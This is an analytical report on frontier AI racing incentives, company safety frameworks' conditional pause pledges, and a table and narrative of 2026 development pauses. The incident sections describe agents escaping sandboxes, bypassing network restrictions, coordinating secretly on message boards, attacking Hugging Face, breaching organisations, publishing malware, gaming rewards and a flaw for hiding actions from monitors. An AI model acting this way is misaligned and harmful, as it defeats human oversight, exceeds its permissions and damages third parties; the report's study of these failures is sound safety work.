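Companies often know more about their own models than their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, which is when the rival first sees it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races for ever. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by secretly speeding up, and beyond a certain length the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. Pacing survives a lag of any length only when the hazard is very high.

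The tolerable lag can be short. With α at 0.40, β at 0.20 and the other numbers as before, all taken as annual rates, a constant hazard of 0.15 sustains pacing if the lag is no more than about 3.1 years. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the cutoff, the limit is about six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag by tracking internal research. They probably understate the value of reducing the lag, because they assume that an AI model is harmless until deployment, although developers already use undeployed models in-house.

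This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing more about rivals usually adds to the danger, but the two papers are about different uses of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close the race is, then each chooses once and rivals can't respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival is still keeping to the pace, and they can retaliate if it is not. A leader that learns a rival is close may be tempted to cut precautions, but a firm gains less from secretly speeding up if its rivals find out quickly. AI companies already publish benchmark scores, so they know roughly how close they are. They know much less about one another's unreleased models, which is the information a pacing agreement would need.

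### How much one company's restraint would achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, quantifies the difference between slowing alone and slowing together. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to devote to making their AI more capable. Each devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

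Two forces make the companies go faster than they would jointly choose. The first is competition for a commercial prize. A company that arrives a year before both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together. The second is that each company weighs only its own loss from a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe caused by any one of them would wipe out all three. Each company therefore ignores two thirds of the loss that its own speed threatens to cause.

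Gan measures the pressure to race by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, just enough to cover the cost of waiting for profits. A racing company requires about 8.3 points, because it ignores part of the hazard, which adds 0.5 to the original 0.25, and because the contest with its rivals adds another 7.5.

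In the baseline, each racing company puts 50% of its compute into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If all the companies follow the common rule that is best for them jointly, each puts 0.06% of its compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best research share is 7.7% and the probability is 47%.

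A cut in research delays arrival less than one might expect, because compute keeps growing in the meantime and a slower company reaches each stage with more of it. With Gan's numbers, the arrival time T in months for a research share of x per cent follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At a share of 50%, T is 18 months by construction. Halving the share to 25% makes the square root 1.41. The last bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 3.59, and T is 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 3.59, or 22.1 months. Halving research therefore adds only about four months to T. If all three companies halved their research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 66%.

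The gain is much smaller when only one company slows. In the following results from Gan, one company commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if it slows alone | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt its share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
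| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a company that almost stops its research achieves little more than a quarter of what a common rule would. Most of that comes from removing its own contribution to the danger. The probability falls by 18 percentage points, of which only four come from rivals slowing in response. If they had not slowed at all, it would still have fallen to about 61%.

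Slowing alone also cuts the company's chance of winning the prize from one third to about 1%. Its rivals finish after about 20 months, some four years before it does.

A short delay lowers a company's chance of the prize much less, but it also achieves much less. Suppose a six-week delay like Anthropic's pushed back one company's arrival date by the full six weeks. By the same formulas, the company's chance of the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. If all three companies delayed by six weeks, the probability of catastrophe would be about 72%.

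When one company slows slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals. With four companies, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each company keeps.

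### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate any real company's risk. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgement. The research share of 50%, the size of the prize and the doubling of compute every six months are also assumptions. Gan used Anthropic's Claude for much of the algebra and code, and reports checking all of its output.

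The contest's importance is partly built in, because Gan sets its strength at whatever level makes racing companies choose the assumed 50%, so it has to account for all the speed that the other forces cannot. Its importance also depends on the order in which the forces are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the companies have started to count the whole hazard of their own research closes 39%, and the average is 65%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. The common rule still helps a great deal in that case, bringing the probability down to 3.8%, but the contest is no longer the main reason companies race.

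If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest in the model makes the assumed research share of 50% a stable choice. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model with median takeoff periods of between 9 and 18 months, so this problem affects a good part of the plausible range. Keeping the contest at its baseline strength gives a stable but faster race, in which companies put 95% of their compute into research when the takeoff period lasts 9 or 12 months.

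The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The danger is then too small to hold companies back to 50%, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, which would put the typical respondent below that threshold. Gan replies that such surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and that the probability should be higher if one happens. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much higher.

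The conclusion that slowing helps at all depends on safety research making steady progress during the delay. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the research made no progress, a delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. The claim that a lone slowdown achieves much less than a joint one is more reliable than any of the percentages, because it assumes only that rivals add to a shared danger and do not fully match the slowdown.

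### Publishing everything, auditing safety and promising to slow

Fewer competitors would slow the race. With two companies instead of three, Gan's model gives a research share of 11% and a catastrophe probability of 53%. With four or five, companies put everything except the 5% for safety into research, and the probability is 81%. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies may respond by racing less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

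More surprisingly, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move everyone's frontier, so each would bear all the danger it added. Both reasons for excess speed would therefore disappear.

The theoretical result requires everyone to publish everything immediately, and real publication would fall well short of that. A delay before release gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private restores the incentive to race. Foreign rivals would also get the findings, which the model leaves out. A partial or late release could also speed up other developers, as McCandlish fears.

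Safety audits do less to slow the race than a common rule on research speed. Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies would offset some of the gain by racing harder and raising research to 75% of compute. A common rule on research speed, combined with the same safety effort, would lower the probability to 4.1%. Audits could therefore be well worth having but still leave most of the danger in place. The model does not measure how well the accord's controls would work.

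Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up from the agreed pace. But the companies in Gan's model set their research share only once and cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies can respond to each other, a pledge to slow down can hold without any law if the hazard is high enough and each company finds out soon enough when the other speeds up.

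## What the companies' own safety policies say about stopping

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised in writing to hold a model back in certain circumstances. Most of these promises are in their safety frameworks, published policies that set out the safeguards required at each capability threshold. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own models against it and can rewrite it. The early pledges to stop applied regardless of what competitors did, but later ones depend much more on competitors' behaviour.

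### OpenAI's offer to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

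Stepping aside goes further than slowing down because it removes a competitor, and in Gan's model having fewer competitors slows the race. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how likely that rival was to succeed. A company confident of its own chances might never decide that the conditions had been met.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, presenting it and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. That view is hard to reconcile with a plan to help one careful project finish first. The Charter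 was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company seems to have dropped the promise from its newest principles without formally withdrawing it.

### Pledges that applied whatever rivals did

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The original policy set out a series of levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

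In October 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses added minimal risk. Version 2.0, released at the same time, kept the pledge but lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to continue only if safeguards kept the remaining risk below them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could do that.

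The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But the commitments are voluntary, and each signatory chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its models exceed them. A company can avoid having to stop by setting a high threshold or judging its safeguards sufficient.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High", one of two thresholds in each area, if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model, but it can continue developing it under tighter security.

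A model at OpenAI's "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At this level, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written those specifications. Another passage is stricter because it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

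The exception for rivals applies to both levels. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI reasons that the world is already more dangerous by then, so its own safeguards can prevent less harm. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

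These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, but the rival's standards still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own, and OpenAI alone judges whether the overall risk has grown. More broadly, the framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. For that reason, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", though it praises the structure as more sensible than the first version's.

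OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December.

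OpenAI has published two related documents this year. The first, from May, explains how its practices fit new Californian and European rules and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The second, *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life and the use of safety cases, which are documented, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Neither is a new version of the framework, so the exception for rivals apparently still stands.

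### Anthropic ties its pledge to a lead

Anthropic replaced its 2023 pledge in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

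Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, which it introduced with version 3.0. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic has warned investors about, also meets the threshold.

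Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

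Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay for this.

The promise to delay when ahead resembles the leader pausing alone in Roussel and colleagues' model, but it may rarely apply. Leads in the public rankings are so brief that Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. A lead in unreleased models could last longer, but Anthropic would know even less about how far behind its rivals were.

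#### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

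Gan's model supports only part of this argument, because a company that slows down alone in the model still makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. For a pause to make things worse, it would need to have some other effect, such as giving careless developers influence that a careful one would have used well. The model cannot be used to test this because its three companies are equally careful.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, but he still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

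*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by an insider who had pushed for the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the insider accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was committing to pause even if its competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The old text therefore allowed the change, but the critics also have a point, because people choosing an employer, or a rival deciding whether to slow down, could rely on the pledge only if they expected it to survive competition.

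#### Changes since February

Version 3.1, of 2 April, made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. The pretraining delay Anthropic announced in November seems to be an example. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to a safety or security risk.

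Version 3.2, dated 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, dated 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, so it no longer counts the threshold as crossed when AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it by the same amount, leaving overall progress constant. The promises to delay therefore apply in fewer circumstances.

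Anthropic may soon add rules on the pace of AI development. Its roadmap of 19 October includes a policy framework on the subject, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, Google reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its main thresholds, called critical capability levels. For thresholds on advanced AI research abilities, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. These rules restrict deployment but do not commit Google to stop training.

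*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, reports that version 3.1 added a new type of capability level and combined the sections on misaligned AI and automated AI research. The new version also raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, which Google must now protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The commentary welcomes these changes but calls the new governance section "thin", because the framework still relies on Google's own judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

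In version 2.0 of its policy, from February 2025, Google said explicitly that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers took similar steps. It argued that these safeguards do much less for society if only one company adopts them. Google's position is looser than OpenAI's exception, since Google did not promise to confirm what a rival had done, announce any change or remain the more careful of the two.

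### When a rival has already released an equal

Suppose a company's newest model can do all the work of its AI researchers, but the safeguards are not ready and a rival has already released an equally capable model. The company's obligations then depend largely on how careful the rival has been.

| Company | If the rival has strong safeguards | If the rival does not | Who decides | Who can overrule |
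|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development | Halt, but OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires | The chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | Delay until its precautions match the rival's | No required delay | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval may be necessary |
| Google (rules of 2025) | Withhold the model from release and large-scale internal use | The same, unless Google relaxes its rules | Internal governance bodies | Google's management |

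Under OpenAI's policy, this model would count as Critical for self-improvement. If the rival has comparable safeguards, the exception does not apply and development must stop. If the rival lacks them, OpenAI may lower its requirements, but it is unclear whether that would lift the halt, because version 2 sets no standard for Critical models that OpenAI could lower. A Safety Advisory Group advises on the decision, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without it, so the board is the only real check inside the company.

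Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead does not apply, because a competitor already has an equal model. Its other promise requires a delay only if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, so a single competitor without them removes the obligation. Anthropic could still choose to wait in either case.

If Anthropic goes ahead and justifies doing so largely by the danger that rivals already pose, both its board and the Trust must approve the risk report. That is a stronger check than OpenAI's, where the board has to step in to reverse a decision. But Anthropic publishes these reports only every three to six months, and each one also covers in-house deployments since the last, so the board and the Trust might not consider the question until researchers are already using the model.

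The outcome changes if the model crosses only a threshold for biological weapons. At its High threshold, OpenAI could continue developing the model but would have to withhold it until adequate safeguards were in place, unless the company used its exception. Anthropic would have to maintain its existing protections, but its promises to delay would not apply, since they cover only automated AI research. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

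Each of these policies binds a company more tightly when its rivals are careful than when they are careless. A company that wants others to wait therefore has a good reason to prove that its own safeguards work. The promises are also weakest when a dangerous model is already in use without safeguards, which is when a second such model could add most to the harm.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company would have to stop if safeguards could not keep its model's risks below its threshold, whatever a rival had done. The company could avoid this by applying the threshold only to the risk its model adds to that already posed by rivals' models, but the threshold would then no longer set a fixed limit on the total risk.

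## The pauses of 2026: causes, scope and cost

In 2026 frontier developers stopped or postponed parts of their own work at least a dozen times, and each company set its own conditions for resuming. The table leaves out the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic did not choose it. Several entries concern reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

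| Company that decided | Dates in 2026 | Trigger | Activity stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to June | Cybersecurity concerns | Public release of Mythos | Internal use | Public release by June |
| Anthropic | April, for about a month | Faulty training tasks | Changes to its RL tasks | Testing and repairs | Restart with a rebuilt system |
| OpenAI | Before July, exact dates undisclosed | Model evaded restrictions | Internal use of a long-horizon model | Use of other models | Limited access restored |
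| OpenAI | From about 20 July | Breach of Hugging Face | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Other runs | Gradual restart after checks |
| Anthropic | From 23 July | Claude's breaches of three organisations | All cybersecurity evaluations | Other work | Restart by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, to late August | The same breaches and a British test | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Other RL | Most restarted by 31 August |
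| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | RL on models meant for release | Other research, products | Restart under tighter security |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs | Restart |
| Meta | Disclosed by 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Products, less capable models | Restart without internet access |
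| OpenAI | 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic | November to January, at least | No incident, it says | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, releases | Still in force on 4 December |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Weak safeguards against misuse | General release of some models | Updates to Fable and Mythos | Unclear |

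### A model that would not give up

OpenAI's first pause involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some staff were using the model under supervision when it began getting around its restrictions.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

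OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

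This pause probably cost OpenAI little, because it affected one unreleased model with few users. OpenAI described it publicly on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked a far more serious failure to the company's own agents (models that use software tools to act on their own).

### The breach of Hugging Face

The trouble had started in May, when OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message from one agent to others to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One internal team noticed signs of both that month, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of these signs. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted cybersecurity evaluations. The rebuild also erased the agents' improvised message board.

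In ExploitGym, agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board on 8 July. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

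The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

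Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not monitoring these evaluations that way at the time.

METR's account is independent but limited. Its researchers looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's response. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that the report notes every removal important to its conclusions.

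### OpenAI's summer pause

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each type of work resume only after checking it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a further measure, a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold then, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates that run's restart to 28 August.

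OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It also had grounds for stopping RL in particular, because it had reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack and found that complex cheating became more common as training went on, and that the training process had rewarded it.

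The pause was narrow. OpenAI's policy team said it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Some Astra training continued under the strictest security controls, while a significant number of other Astra runs were on hold until they could meet those controls.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

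### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was assigned to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, since it covers only the most serious alerts, but the delay suggests that the summer's repairs had not made stopping a run routine.

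OpenAI abandoned training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps.

The announcement came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed separate incidents involving US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company's agents had found keys for retrieving Department of Education data and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither incident appeared to expose non-public information. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

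The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Its statement put the restart 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts from the incident on 20 September. If the wider pause began on the day OpenAI announced it, that pause lasted six days.

OpenAI found and fixed problems during its pause. Agents it set to attack its research systems discovered previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted training with internet access blocked.

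Outside reviewers have confirmed less. METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

#### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model, planned for release in October, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

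This went further than pausing a training run, because OpenAI had already paid for most of the model and could not sell it. OpenAI may have reused some of the work in GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks later.

### Anthropic examines its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

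In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company hosting the tests.

The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not, and it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

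The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's explanation became less reassuring over the following weeks. In July it considered the three breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. By 31 August it also described two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

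Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed the pause on 31 August. By then most of this training had restarted, though some of the riskiest tasks still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Evaluations by outside partners had also resumed, under stricter rules. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

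The same document includes an experiment that helps explain why both companies stopped RL. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports pausing to repair flawed training tasks, although Anthropic does not claim that such tasks are the only cause of misalignment.

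#### Earlier work, before any known breach

Some of Anthropic's larger interruptions came before the July discoveries. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that checked them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents these moves alongside the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic dates them to the spring. They show that a developer will sometimes divert substantial effort from its products before an embarrassing failure becomes public. But they did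 not prevent such a failure, because the work had overlooked evaluations run by outside partners.

### Delays without an incident

Anthropic's pretraining delay, which Amodei described as proactive, is the clearest precautionary case. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has used the time to set up tightly restricted computing clusters, which should make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It is also replacing outside software with its own and checking whether major changes to its training methods would make models harder to monitor. The 14-day waiting period is a separate measure.

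The extent of the hold on general releases is less clear. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models but had also kept releasing new ones, including updates to Fable and Mythos. The release record better fits the narrower account in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, which reports that Anthropic postponed some launches because the safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

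Anthropic had made a similar decision in April, when it said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. But by June it had released the model and filed for a stock-market listing, The Next Web reported. By August it was offering Fable 5 with safeguards to general customers and Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards to selected partners. A hold of this kind can therefore end with the company offering the underlying model in a safer product or to a restricted group of users.

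Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He used the delay as evidence that companies can manage by themselves, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic cite their own pauses as reasons for common rules.

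### What the September pause cost OpenAI

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they were arguing for shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. That gave them a reason to emphasise the cost, and the public record shows little sign of it.

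OpenAI kept releasing products, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna in late September. These models had presumably finished training already. A pause in training would delay later models, so its effects should have appeared in October or November.

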